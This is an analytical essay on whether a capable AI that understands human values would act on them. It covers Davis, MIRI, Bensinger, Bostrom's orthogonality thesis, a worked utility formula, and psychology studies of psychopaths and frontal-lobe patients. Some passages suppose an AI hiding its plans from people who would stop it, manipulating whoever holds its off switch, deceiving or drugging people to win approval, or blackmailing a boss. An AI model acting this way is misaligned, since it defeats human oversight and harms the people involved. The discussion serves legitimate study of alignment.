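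The people, such as Florence Nightingale, have to be dead because a machine might change the minds of living people. Loosemore discusses an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on these dangers, in which a machine with the goal of satisfying its programmers rewires their brains until they are satisfied.

Suppose the makers have chosen Nightingale, Gandhi and Frederick Douglass, and the owner then tells the machine to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine considers mining the iron under a city. To apply Davis's instruction, it has to do four things.

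1. It has to foresee that buildings will collapse and that people will lose their homes or die.
2. It has to work out what Nightingale, Gandhi and Douglass would have thought of this. None of them left an opinion on mining by robots, so it must reason from what they said and did about human suffering.
3. It has to judge that most of them would have disapproved, and seriously. "Mostly" and "seriously" are vague words, and it has to take them roughly as its makers meant them.
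4. It has to drop the plan for that reason.

Common sense covers the first three. It gives the machine a correct belief about three dead people, but the machine still has to treat this belief as a veto. If it weighed disapproval against paperclips, enough paperclips would outweigh the disapproval, as they outweigh every other loss in Bostrom's story. The veto has to come from the makers, who gave the instruction and built the machine so that instructions bind it.

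There is a good argument for Davis's view. In Bostrom's story, the makers have got a superintelligent machine to act on one instruction, to make paperclips, and it is unclear why they couldn't get it to act on another. If they couldn't make it act on instructions at all, it wouldn't be pursuing paperclips either. Anyone who tells the story has to explain why the machine adopts the absurd goal but not the sensible prohibition.

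The most likely explanation is that the prohibition is harder to write. An engineer can build a paperclip counter into a machine that understands nothing, but not a rule against doing what the dead would disapprove of. Davis says his proposal is impossible until there is an AI with very powerful understanding. Engineers can therefore give a machine the absurd goal years before they can add the safeguard.

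Even if Davis's instruction worked, it would still let a machine do many silly things. A machine that bought its wire honestly and filled a warehouse with paperclips nobody needed would hardly have shocked Gandhi, but its owner would have got what he said rather than what he meant. Davis was trying to prevent a catastrophe, and makers would have to tell a machine something else to get it to do what its owner meant.

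Davis also firmly opposed letting the machine improve on human morality, as Bostrom had hoped it might. The machine might decide that people are vermin, as the King of Brobdingnag does in *Gulliver's Travels*, and Davis thinks we would be entitled to resist even if it were right. He would feel safer with a superintelligence guided by the morality of 2014, "or for that matter by 1700 morality", than with one that worked out morality for itself. But in 1700 many admired people saw little wrong with slavery, which Davis wants his rule to prevent. The rule's effect would depend heavily on who chose the dead people it relies on. Mitchell, by contrast, wants machines to grow up in society and acquire values of their own.

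### The replies to Davis

MIRI objects that an AI could come to understand human morality without becoming moral, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without adopting them. This is true, but Davis had not denied it. MIRI's objection about timing is a bigger problem for him. Suppose engineers want a machine to do what Gandhi would have wanted. If they write the rule before the machine is intelligent, they have to define "Gandhi" and "preference" in code themselves, and they will get something wrong. If they wait until the machine understands both better than they do, they have to rely on its help and trust its answers, so they need to have already built in some simpler safeguards.

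Davis's proposal therefore depends on a stage at which a machine understands the rule well enough to apply it but is still too weak to resist correction. He would probably say that his off switch guarantees such a stage. He wants a device inside the robot, out of its reach, that cuts the power on a signal or, more dramatically, sets off a small grenade.

MIRI also disputes the comparison with vision. Researchers can easily tell whether a program is getting better at visual puzzles, but people disagree about ethics, and a machine with faulty ethics isn't necessarily any less powerful. A company would soon notice that its robot couldn't see, but might not notice that its morals were slightly off. This argument is doubtful when applied to understanding ethics, since a machine that misunderstood people would often fail at its tasks, as Davis pointed out about manipulators. It works much better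 when applied to following ethics, because a failure there may not make the machine any less capable. MIRI is more receptive to Davis's proposal about the dead, and notes that Bostrom himself wants to tie a machine's values to "an object at a particular time", but it still suspects there are loopholes.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, suggests one. A machine that is forbidden to do anything immoral decides to build another machine with slightly weaker safeguards. People who judge actions by their consequences would probably call this immoral, but others might call it only foolish, and it is even harder to say what Nightingale would have called it. The forum author also thinks that the chosen people needn't be dead, because the makers could refer to what a living person would have disapproved of in 2015. He has little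 faith in an off switch if the machine can manipulate the person holding it.

The same author suggests that working out what the dead would have wanted may be very hard for a machine, and that taking over the economy may be easier. In that case, the doomsday machine would be built before its safeguard. A less careful rival might also be hastily building a machine with no safeguard, which is close to what Davis had conceded about foolish and malicious people.

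Davis's review and the book's question about paperclips both assume that a machine able to do that much harm would already understand people well. If machines could become that dangerous first, both would be in doubt. Marcus's remarks to Fridman give this objection some support, since he expected machines to understand the physical world before they understood people. The best defence is that taking over an economy depends largely on understanding people. That is plausible for a machine that gains power by negotiation and persuasion, but less so for one that does its damage with engineering alone.

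### Which view the book holds

In his 2014 review, Davis argued that a superintelligence would have to understand ethics in order to manipulate people. Five years later, he and Marcus asked in their book how a machine could be so capable and yet clueless about human values. The argument is much the same, but the review included a second, very short step about getting the machine to follow what it understands. The book's question omits that step, so it reads as if understanding human values were enough.

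*Rebooting AI* therefore takes the two-step view when Marcus and Davis advise engineers, but briefly relies on the package view when they dismiss the paperclip scenario. Their advice to engineers is the better guide to what they think. It agrees with Marcus's proposal for a committee and Davis's proposal about admirable dead people, in which people choose the values and the machine only has to understand them. Marcus and Davis can fairly say that a machine with common sense would know we didn't want the world turned into paperclips, and that its makers could then forbid it. If they meant that the machine would hold back without being forbidden, Davis had already granted in 2014 that somebody could build one that wouldn't hold back.

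Neither Marcus nor Davis has since given up the view that understanding should be built first. Prometheus Root notes that current language models can find the nearest department store that isn't Macy's, a request that Marcus and Davis had used to show the limits of 2019 systems. It adds that Marcus still argues that statistical correlation without real understanding will break down when the stakes are higher. In 2023 Davis surveyed more than a hundred tests of common sense in machines and concluded that many were flawed, so he would presumably want more than a high score as proof that a machine had common sense.

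Marcus's tone about the dangers of AI has changed more than his diagnosis. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. That May he told a United States Senate subcommittee that the government should review the safety of such systems before companies released them widely, as it does with new drugs. He also asked for funding for research into machines that could reason about what they were doing, because he thought existing ones were poor at behaving ethically.

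In 2019 Marcus wanted a committee to write rules for machines, and by 2023 he was asking for rules for the companies that make them. That is a reasonable request in the meantime for someone who thinks machines need understanding before rules. If machines still have no concept of harm, as Marcus believes, a rule against harm can only bind the people who build them.

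## Does knowing what people want lead to doing it?

Marcus and Davis did not believe that a machine could be able to take over the world and yet be clueless about human values. Mitchell thought Russell's climate system was crazy for much the same reason. Both objections concern an imaginary machine, so we can test the reasoning before looking for evidence. The package view rests on the following premises.

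1. A machine that could turn the world into paperclips would have to understand people very well, because people would try to stop it.
2. A machine that understood people that well would know that whoever ordered the paperclips did not mean this.
3. A machine that knows what its instructions meant will act on that meaning.
4. Therefore, a machine that could turn the world into paperclips would not do so.

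The conclusion follows if the premises are true. A machine that did its damage by engineering alone might not need to understand people, but suppose it would. Most writers who worry about such machines accept that the machines would know what people want. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) even says this "was never in question". The same paper describes the ability to work out what others think and want as "dual-use", since it helps an agent manipulate people as well as serve them. To care about our preferences for their own sake, a machine would need preferences about preferences, and that capacity could also make it spiteful.

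In the third premise, the machine goes from a belief about what someone else wants to a choice of its own. A pickpocket knows that his victims want to keep their money but takes it anyway, and a chess player works out what her opponent wants in order to prevent it.

### Clips and approval

Suppose an agent scores every plan with a formula and carries out the plan with the highest score:

U = clips + w × approval

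Here "clips" is the number of paperclips a plan will make, and "approval" is how much people would like the result. The makers choose the weight w, which sets how many clips one unit of approval is worth. Plan A makes a million clips (10^6) and has an approval of +1. Plan B makes a trillion (10^12) by mining under cities and has an approval of −1,000. The agent predicts these figures perfectly.

| Weight on approval (w) | Score of plan A | Score of plan B | Agent chooses |
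|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,001 | 999,999,999,000 | B |
| 1 million | 2 million | 999 billion | B |
| 999 million | 1 billion | 1 billion | either |
| 2 billion | 2.001 billion | −1 trillion | A |

Plan B scores higher whenever 10^12 − 1,000w is greater than 10^6 + w, which is true for every w below 999 million. The agent has no false beliefs and knows exactly how much people would hate plan B, but at a weight of 1 their hatred lowers the plan's score by the equivalent of only a thousand clips out of a trillion.

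An agent with no knowledge of people predicts zero approval for both plans. At a weight of 1, it chooses B, and so does the perfect predictor, so knowing what people want makes no difference. At a weight of 2 billion, the ignorant agent still chooses B, but the perfect predictor chooses A. Common sense changes the choice at that weight, but only because the makers set the weight high enough. Marcus and Davis are therefore right that a concern for people is useless in a machine that can't predict what will upset them.

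A weight high enough to keep the machine in check may also stop being enough once the machine becomes more capable. Suppose it finds a plan C, which makes 10^15 clips with the same approval as plan B. Plan C scores higher than plan A until w reaches about 999 billion. The makers could avoid this by treating serious disapproval as a veto, as Davis wanted to do with the disapproval of admirable people now dead. But any agent that gives approval a high weight also has a reason to get it the easy way, by deceiving or drugging people.

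An agent that gives approval zero weight would still be interested in it, because people who disapprove may interfere. If they stopped plan B 9,999 times out of 10,000, leaving no clips each time, its expected output would still be 10^8 clips, a hundred times that of plan A. The agent could improve the odds by hiding the plan, and a better understanding of people would help it do so.

### Bensinger's genie

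Rob Bensinger made the general point in a 2013 essay, "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care", partly in answer to Loosemore. He argues that a superintelligent genie may understand a wish completely and have no interest in what the wisher meant by it. In his example, he asks the genie to fulfil his values and ends up in a heap of ashes, even though the genie is intelligent enough to understand the wish and powerful enough to grant it, and nobody made it malicious.

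One proposal is to tell the machine to do what we mean, on the grounds that a machine clever enough to be dangerous is clever enough to follow that instruction. Bensinger's objection, like MIRI's to Davis, is about timing. He expects the makers to write the goal into a "seed", an early program that can't yet understand such an instruction but later improves itself into a superintelligence. If they get the goal slightly wrong, the superintelligence will eventually know this, and know that they regret it, but will still have the goal they gave it. Bensinger also points out that writing good software and understanding human preferences are different skills, so a seed with only the first could become very powerful before it learned much about us.

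His distinction between knowing what people want and caring about it holds up, as the formula shows. His reasons for thinking that an AI's makers can't get it from knowing to caring are more dated, because he pictures them writing a goal by hand into a program that understands nothing. Companies that build language models first train them on vast amounts of human writing and only then shape their conduct. By then the model has some grasp of what people mean, and its makers can draw on that understanding. Finding out how well this works requires experiments on trained models.

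### Doing what the speaker meant

If the agent tries to do what the speaker meant, instead of counting clips, it has to work out what that was. It considers two readings of the order. On the sensible reading, the speaker wanted a useful number of clips and no harm, so plan A scores 1 and plan B scores −1,000. On the literal reading, the speaker wanted as many clips as possible regardless of the harm, so plan A scores 0 and plan B scores 1.

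Let p be the probability that the agent gives to the sensible reading. Plan A's expected score is p, and plan B's is 1 − 1,001p. Plan A scores higher as long as p is greater than 1/1,002. To choose plan B, the agent would have to be more than 99.9% sure that the speaker wanted clips at any cost.

Common sense makes a great deal of difference to this agent, because its choice depends on p, which is a belief, and common sense improves beliefs. The agent that counted clips chose badly because of w, which its makers set. Anyone who knows what paperclips are for, and that people live in the cities above the iron, will think the literal reading is almost certainly not what was meant.

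The learner that Russell proposes in *Human Compatible*, and that Mitchell found too passive, has an objective of this kind. Slate Star Codex's review of the book gives some paperclip examples. A machine that is nearly sure its owner wants a metal rod bent into clips, but sees a small chance that he wants the whole world converted, asks before it does anything. If it starts turning his dog into clips and he shouts and lunges for the off switch, it takes the lunge as evidence that it has misunderstood him and lets him switch it off.

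This approach has gaps. The reviewer retells Russell's example of a robot with excellent evidence that somebody values a paperclip at 80 cents, when she actually values it at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. A robot that never considers this possibility can't learn it, and one that considers every possibility learns only what she wanted at one particular minute in her bedroom. Russell admitted that there was no working example of a machine that could solve this problem. The objective also doesn't protect anybody from a speaker who means harm.

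The makers had to replace the objective "make clips" with "do what the speaker meant", because common sense didn't supply the new one. The machine's understanding became useful for safety only after they made that change.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called his thesis "orthogonality" because he pictures intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and he uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. On that definition the thesis is hard to deny, because skill at finding means doesn't settle which ends to pursue.

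Russell defended the thesis in his 2019 reply to critics and traced it to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. His example is a self-driving car, which can take any address as its destination. Making it a better driver won't make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17. Mitchell could fairly answer that her argument doesn't cover machines as narrow as a car.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought it impossible for a program to be smart enough to subvert human society for the sake of its goals without understanding the problems it was causing. Russell agrees that the machine may understand them. But they are problems because they damage something that people value and left out of the machine's goal, and the machine pursues only that goal, so they are "none of its concern". Russell can therefore accept Brooks's claim about understanding and still conclude that the machine could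 cause harm.

However, the thesis is about what is possible, and we also want to know what is likely. Someone could build a car whose brake pedal sounds the horn, but that doesn't help us estimate how many such cars exist. Bostrom adds in a note that the thesis doesn't make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. This difficulty applies to making paperclips as much as to being kind. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people replace the claim about possibility with a much stronger one about probability, and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI.

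*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues more cautiously that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare, or an aversion to power. If most possible goals would lead an agent to seek power, nobody should be extremely confident before releasing a system that the system won't. This is enough to refute the third premise, which states what the machine *will* do, but it doesn't show how often a machine that knows what we meant would act otherwise.

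*The domain of orthogonality* raises a more philosophical objection. If some moral truths motivate anyone who understands them, a sufficiently intelligent machine would understand them and be motivated by them, so a large part of Bostrom's graph would be empty. Philosophers have argued for centuries over whether such truths exist, and it is far from certain that they do. Bostrom could also reply that a machine might fail to understand such truths and still plan extremely well, which is all he means by intelligence.

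Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The prediction that machines will outgrow human control is about general intelligence, but Bostrom's thesis holds only for this narrow, instrumental kind, which takes its goals as given. If so, the two claims can't be combined into an argument for existential risk. But a machine able to reflect on its goal might still keep it, as people often do with theirs. Müller and Cannon concede that a purely instrumental machine could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, and a paperclip maximizer would be a case of bad design.

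*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) sides with Bostrom. It uses "wisdom" to mean asking whether a goal is worth pursuing, and denies that more computing power and better data would produce it. It argues that if intelligence implied wisdom, the orthogonality thesis would be false. This is correct, but anyone who believes that intelligence implies wisdom will conclude that the thesis is false.

### Loosemore on machines that ignore their mistakes

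Loosemore addresses the third premise by arguing that a machine which saw that its plan conflicted with its makers' intentions, and went ahead anyway, would have to be bad at reasoning in general. He has in mind machines like the one in Marcus's New Yorker article that puts everybody on a dopamine drip. Its programmers tell it that the plan must come from a design error. The machine knows that its concepts are imprecise, that its probabilities may be off, and that it often has to cut a search short, yet it behaves as if its conclusion couldn't be wrong. Loosemore calls this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", and he thinks no coherent mind could follow it while knowing so thoroughly that it is fallible. A machine that dismissed the evidence this time would presumably have always done so, and would never have become superintelligent.

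He insists that the argument assumes only logical consistency, not human values. That makes it better than an argument that assumes the machine is decent.

Whether Loosemore's argument works depends on what the machine has concluded. If it believes that a dopamine drip is what its makers meant by pleasure, it is wrong, and keeping that belief against overwhelming evidence would make it a poor reasoner. But it may believe only that the drip scores highest on the measure in its code. That is true, and the programmers' protests are no evidence against it. A reader made the same point in a comment under the essay, using the example of programmers who write a definition of benevolence, B001, and tell the machine to maximize it. The machine can discover that people mean something else by benevolence, B002, but the reader asked why a machine built to maximize B001 would switch. Loosemore answered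 that this only repeated the position his essay had demolished, but the essay never explains why the mismatch should matter to such a machine. The clip-counting agent can likewise correct every mistaken belief and still choose plan B.

Loosemore is more convincing on how to build a safer machine. He recommends a design that tries to satisfy many weak constraints at once instead of depending on a single goal statement. He says about seven billion people already work this way, while no rigidly logical system has reached a human level. If such a machine also had code that checked its plans against its makers' wishes and made the final decision, it would probably abandon the drip because so many other constraints would count against it.

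But somebody has to include people's wishes among the constraints. In his replies to readers, Loosemore sets aside the case in which nobody tried to give the machine empathy. He says that would be like designing a bridge without trying to use materials that could bear a person's weight. So he accepts that designers put the empathy in, as in the two-step view. He disagrees with people who expect the machine to turn out murderous even when its designers have done their best.

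### Petersen on what counts as a paperclip

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) begins by asking what counts as a paperclip. He asks whether staples count, or clips only 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy that they would snap at the first use. He also asks about perfect clips that will never hold any paper because the machine has used up all the paper and all the people. If a clip must have some chance of being useful, a machine built to maximize paperclips is much less threatening. Nobody could settle all such questions in advance, so a machine with a goal of any complexity has to work out the details for itself.

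This leads to a puzzle that Petersen takes from Hume. A machine needs some standard for correcting a final goal, or the change is arbitrary, but then that standard looks like its real final goal. Petersen answers that the machine fills in a vague goal by making it fit with everything else it believes and wants. People do this when they work out what they really want from life. His example is Scrooge, who comes to prefer cheer to money and is better for it.

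Petersen then argues that an agent's goals must also fit together over time. He uses Derek Parfit's example of an imaginary man who doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday, and so would choose agony on a Tuesday over much milder pain on a Wednesday. When Tuesday came, the man would want to cancel, so he would have to plot against his later self. The philosopher Sharon Street suggests he might hire thugs to drag him to the painful operation. Petersen doubts that such a man is a single rational agent.

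A machine also has to cooperate with its later selves, and because it can copy itself, there is no sharp line between a later self and a descendant. Petersen thinks the machine will also see its designers as its predecessors, ask why they wanted paperclips, and settle on making useful ones. If the designer was a mad scientist, her purposes still connect with other people's. In his view, a machine that tries to reconcile everybody's purposes is already reasoning ethically.

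The step from caring about my later self to caring about my maker is doubtful. I have a reason to make sure my later self keeps my goals, because that is how they get achieved. Honouring my maker's purposes does nothing for my goals unless I already care about my maker. People know that natural selection shaped their desires in ways that favoured having children, and many use contraception without feeling that they have misunderstood themselves. Petersen could reply that the machine's goal has a gap, and that its makers' purposes are the natural way to fill it. They may be, but a machine could also fill the gap by counting every tiny clip, which is simpler and gives a higher total.

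Petersen grants that a thoroughly coherent Caligula might set out to maximize suffering, so he doesn't claim that coherence alone makes an agent good. He also allows that someone might specify a prototype clip exactly, down to the alloy and dimensions, and that a goal this simple might be enough for a real superintelligence. In that case, he writes, "we would still be in serious trouble". He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%.

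### Values and knowledge learned together

A machine might also learn its values along with its knowledge, making the two hard to separate afterwards. Heylighen (2026) argues this from biology in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. Animals evolved to notice what mattered for their survival, so their perception already involves evaluation. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Any intelligent agent needs some such filter because it can't examine every possibility. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of some 60 turns has around 4 × 10^88 possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe, and possibilities in the real world are unlimited.

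On this account, a language model gets its filter from human writing, in which facts and values are mixed together. It continues a text as a person plausibly would. Heylighen imagines a very intelligent model that knows how to make paperclips out of living tissue and is asked to design a system that maximizes paperclip production. He puts the probability that it would suggest feeding people into the factory at zero. Hardly anything in its training would make that a plausible next step, so the model would not form the plan and then reject it on moral grounds.

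This argument is the best case for the package view, because it explains why understanding and values might arrive together in a machine that has had no childhood. It also avoids Mitchell's inference from people to machines in general, since this kind of machine learns from what people have written. But a filter that selects what is relevant needn't exclude what is wrong. Chess programs can't search 10^88 sequences either, and they beat every human player with a filter that contains only what helps to win. Heylighen is right that such filters don't carry over from chess to everything else. A filter learned from human writing would carry over, but it would include the aims of swindlers and murderers along with everyone else's. He thinks it highly unlikely that the texts contain plans for murder, but detective novels contain such plans.

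Heylighen also concedes that a model could behave badly. While trying to save its user from dismissal, it might find something to blackmail the boss with, so developers need guardrails, meaning training that makes it refuse such things. He thinks it would be a bad idea for a developer to force a model to maximize a single measure, since the stronger the pressure, the more likely the model is to exploit loopholes, as in the story of Midas. He doesn't expect such a machine to destroy humanity, because it would be less intelligent without its other values and could never list every obstacle to its plan, from termites to sunspots. But it could pursue its plan without removing every obstacle, as a mining company does.

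### What is left of the claim

Loosemore, Petersen and Heylighen each describe a machine for which the third premise would probably be true. The designers of Loosemore's machine made its plans subject to their wishes, Petersen's has a goal too vague to pursue without asking what it was for, and Heylighen's learned what to do and how the world works from the same texts. None of their arguments covers a capable machine under strong pressure to raise a simple measure, and all three writers say so or come close to it.

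The premise therefore needs a condition. A machine that knows what its instructions meant will act on that meaning if its makers succeeded in making that its goal, or if it learned its goals from people and nobody has since pushed it towards something narrower. With that condition, common sense does prevent the absurd cases that come from misunderstanding, including most of those Marcus and Davis had in mind. Mitchell could add that any machine capable enough to be dangerous will meet the condition because it can't be built any other way, but that is a prediction about engineering, and nobody has shown that it must be true.

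## Evidence from people whose moral knowledge and conduct come apart

Mitchell's argument about machines starts from her view that intelligence, emotion and values can't easily be separated in people. Neurologists and psychologists have evidence on this from patients who kept their intelligence but lost their judgment, and from offenders who seem to know that what they do is wrong and do it anyway.

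### Frontal damage in an adult

The patient known as EVR was a successful accountant, happily married with two children, and a leading member of his community. After surgeons removed a tumour from his brain, he was left with damage to the lower and inner parts of both frontal lobes. Eslinger and Damasio reported in 1985 that he then drifted through several jobs, went bankrupt after a risky venture with a disreputable partner, and divorced twice in two years. According to *Executive function in high-functioning autism*, he could take two hours or more to choose a restaurant. Yet his intelligence and memory were above average, and he did very well on many neuropsychological tests.

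Eslinger and Damasio called this condition "acquired sociopathy". *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* explains that they contrasted EVR with lifelong psychopaths, who in their view never learn socially acceptable behaviour. EVR had learned it and practised it for most of his life. In 1991, Saver and Damasio tested his knowledge of social situations and found it intact, although he no longer acted on it.

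EVR's case gives Mitchell some support. The usual explanation is that the damage blunted his emotions. If that is right, scoring high on intelligence tests isn't enough to manage one's life, and the superhuman reasoner without emotions that she mocks might not be able to run a business, let alone take over the planet. But EVR also shows that someone can still know how people ought to behave after he has stopped behaving that way, as her critics say. He is a poor model for the paperclip maximizer because he also became bad at getting what he wanted for himself, while Bostrom's machine is extremely good at getting what it wants.

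EVR is also only one case, and it doesn't identify a part of the brain that stores values. Other patients have changed in similar ways after damage to other areas, such as the anterior temporal lobes. *Economic and social values in the brain*, a review of research on such patients, concludes that the exact mechanism behind their social problems is still unclear.

### Frontal damage in infancy

Anderson, Bechara and colleagues (1999), in *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage*, described two patients whose frontal damage dated from infancy. One of them, subject B, was three months old when surgeons removed a tumour from his right frontal lobe. He recovered very well and reached normal developmental milestones. In his first years at school, he had mild trouble controlling his behaviour and getting on with other children, and by nine he lacked motivation and had little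 to do with other people. He was 23 when the researchers first saw him. Unlike EVR, both patients also had impaired moral reasoning.

Two patients are too few to establish a rule, but *The neurobiology of moral sense*, a broader review, comes to a similar conclusion. Damage to these areas interferes with the normal development of moral judgment, and damage before the age of 16 can lead to severe antisocial behaviour that persists despite repeated attempts to correct it.

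This may be the best clinical evidence for Mitchell's view. EVR kept the moral knowledge he had acquired with a healthy brain, but the infants apparently needed a healthy brain to acquire it. A machine that lacked whatever the frontal lobes contribute might therefore never understand people well enough to outwit them.

But the same cases weaken her hope that a machine's social upbringing would give it good values. Subject B grew up at home and went to school with other children, and that wasn't enough. Children seem to need something in the brain that lets upbringing take hold. If the same is true of machines, engineers would have to build that in before the machine's upbringing began, and nobody knows what it is.

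### Psychopaths and the pyjama test

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include callousness, manipulation, impulsiveness, and a lack of guilt and empathy. Clinicians usually diagnose it with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, scoring a person from interviews and records. Hervey Cleckley, the psychiatrist who shaped the modern idea of the disorder, compared it to colour-blindness. In *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, Sackris quotes Cleckley's description of a patient who could say glibly that he understood moral values but had no way of realizing that he didn't.

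Robert Blair tried to test this in 1995 with a task from child psychology. Children as young as three distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. They think speaking without raising a hand would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but hitting another child would be wrong even with the teacher's permission. Blair concluded that psychopaths were "significantly more likely to fail to make the moral/conventional distinction". An adult psychopath might say that wearing pyjamas to a restaurant is just as forbidden as hitting the waiter.

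That mistake is surprising in someone who supposedly can't see that anything is wrong. Blair's sample was small. The adult psychopaths erred by condemning nearly everything, whereas young psychopaths in similar research tended to permit nearly everything. The stories had also been written for children, and an offender who condemns the pyjamas may want the psychologist to think well of him.

Aharoni and colleagues (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, made this strategy harder to use. They gave the task to 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy and to healthy people outside prison. They told participants that exactly half the acts were moral violations, so anyone who called everything immoral would get half the answers wrong. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores didn't predict their performance, but IQ and some components of psychopathy did.

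In *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2014), the philosopher Neil Levy argues that the new format made the task too easy, because telling people how many acts belong in each category helps them sort the list. He notes that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in their answers, and suggests that clever people can pick up the pattern from how others talk. The emotional component of psychopathy did predict worse results. Levy takes this to mean that when their cleverness fails, psychopaths have to rely on their own defective judgment.

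Levy may well be right that some of these prisoners had no moral concepts of their own, but that matters less for the argument about machines. Someone who can work out from other people's talk which acts they consider immoral can predict their reactions, and understanding has meant only this in the paperclip debate. In the same way, Cleckley's colour-blind patient could learn the order of the lights at a crossing and stop when everyone else did. A machine that knew morality only in this way could still use that knowledge to stay out of trouble.

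### Do psychopaths know but not care?

Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, compared 14 psychopathic offenders with 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men in the Netherlands. Each man read 21 moral dilemmas. Seven were impersonal, like flipping a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five, and 14 were personal, like pushing a heavy man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. All three groups were more willing to do harm in the impersonal cases, and the groups did not differ significantly on either kind of dilemma. They also did not differ significantly on direct questions, such as how important it is to keep a promise to a friend.

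The researchers had chosen these dilemmas because an earlier team had given them to patients with frontal damage like EVR's. Those patients judged most cases as other people did, but were more willing to approve of a repugnant act that would save several lives. Bostrom's machine makes similar trades, for paperclips instead of lives, so the patients' answers slightly support Mitchell's view that emotion keeps judgment in check. The Dutch psychopaths didn't show this pattern, although their hormonal response was flat in a separate stress test.

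Fourteen psychopaths are too few to establish the claim in the paper's title. With groups of 14 and 35, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large. On average, the psychopaths were more willing than the healthy men to act in eight of the 11 dilemmas where the harm would help other people, by 20 to 40 percentage points in four of them. A larger study might have found that some of these gaps were real. Cima and her colleagues also classed men as psychopaths if they scored at least 26 on a checklist, whereas North American researchers usually require 30.

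They also asked each man "Would you X?", a question about what he would do rather than whether it would be right. A person who knows what is right but doesn't care should answer the two questions differently. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues, 2013) asked both questions in a study of 102 students. Those with more psychopathic traits were more willing to choose the sacrifice, but not more likely to judge it right. "It's immoral, but I'd do it!" is the title of a 2016 paper by Pletti and colleagues.

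*Beyond Trolleyology* describes an experiment that comes closer to separating understanding from caring. The experimenters gave dilemmas to American online workers and asked some whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others whether society would. If psychopathic people merely misunderstood society's standards, psychopathy would be related to both kinds of answers in the same way. The results suggested that both misunderstanding and different personal standards play a part.

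### The meta-analysis

Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants. They included only sacrificial dilemmas, like the trolley cases, and tests of moral reasoning in the tradition of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. The Kohlberg tests ask, for example, which reasons matter most in deciding whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife.

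The correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgment was 0.14, so psychopathy accounted for about 2% of the variation in people's answers. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies and only 0.03 in unpublished ones, which suggests that the true correlation may be lower, although the difference wasn't quite statistically significant. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld conclude that psychopaths may understand morality much better than most people assume, and may behave badly because they care little about it, control their impulses poorly or lack empathy.

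The small correlation doesn't prove that psychopaths understand morality normally. It averages studies whose results vary widely, and all of them used hypothetical situations that people rarely face. For the dilemmas, Marshall and her colleagues also counted a willingness to sacrifice one person for several as the unusual answer, though many moral philosophers would give it. A low correlation on such a measure is weak evidence about whether psychopaths grasp ordinary wrongs such as cheating a friend.

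There is also some evidence of a more specific gap. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, argue that the standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply without feeling anything. When they asked separately about frightening people and physically hurting them, they found that psychopathy affected judgments about causing fear. If they are right, some moral knowledge depends on emotion. A psychopath could state the rule against threats and still underestimate how bad it is to be threatened.

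A second analysis by Marshall and her colleagues covered six studies of what people say they value. Higher psychopathy was associated with less concern about harm (a correlation of −0.26) and fairness (−0.17), and with slightly less concern about purity and authority. One of these studies, *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders* (Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl, 2011), found that among 222 male offenders, those with higher psychopathy scores gave less support to preventing harm and to fairness, but not to the other three values on the questionnaire. These correlations aren't large either, but the one for harm is stronger than the link between psychopathy and unusual judgment, which is roughly what we would expect if psychopaths differ more in what they care about than in what they know.

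Sackris suggests why the search for a moral deficit has gone badly. He doubts that people have a separate faculty of moral judgment, and thinks they judge moral questions with the same general ability they use to judge everything else. If so, a disorder couldn't remove moral judgment and leave the rest intact. This fits Mitchell's view of the mind as integrated and supports Davis's claim that a machine clever enough to understand people would understand their ethics. But Sackris's argument is only about judgment, and if psychopaths judge as well as anyone, their conduct must have some other cause.

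### The sociopath objection

One reader of Mitchell's 2021 paper thought it plausible that advanced machines would have the traits she lists, such as common sense, emotions, the biases of a culture and a sense of being independent agents. He objected that none of these traits directly solves the problem of bad goals. Sociopaths have all of these traits, he wrote, and we wouldn't want sociopaths to have superhuman intelligence.

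The studies mostly support him. Psychopathic offenders have common sense and grew up in society, and they do well enough on tests of moral knowledge that researchers struggle to tell them from other people. Mitchell concedes the objection when she replies to Harris that sociopaths have some kind of deficit, because they are deficient in exactly what would make a powerful machine safe.

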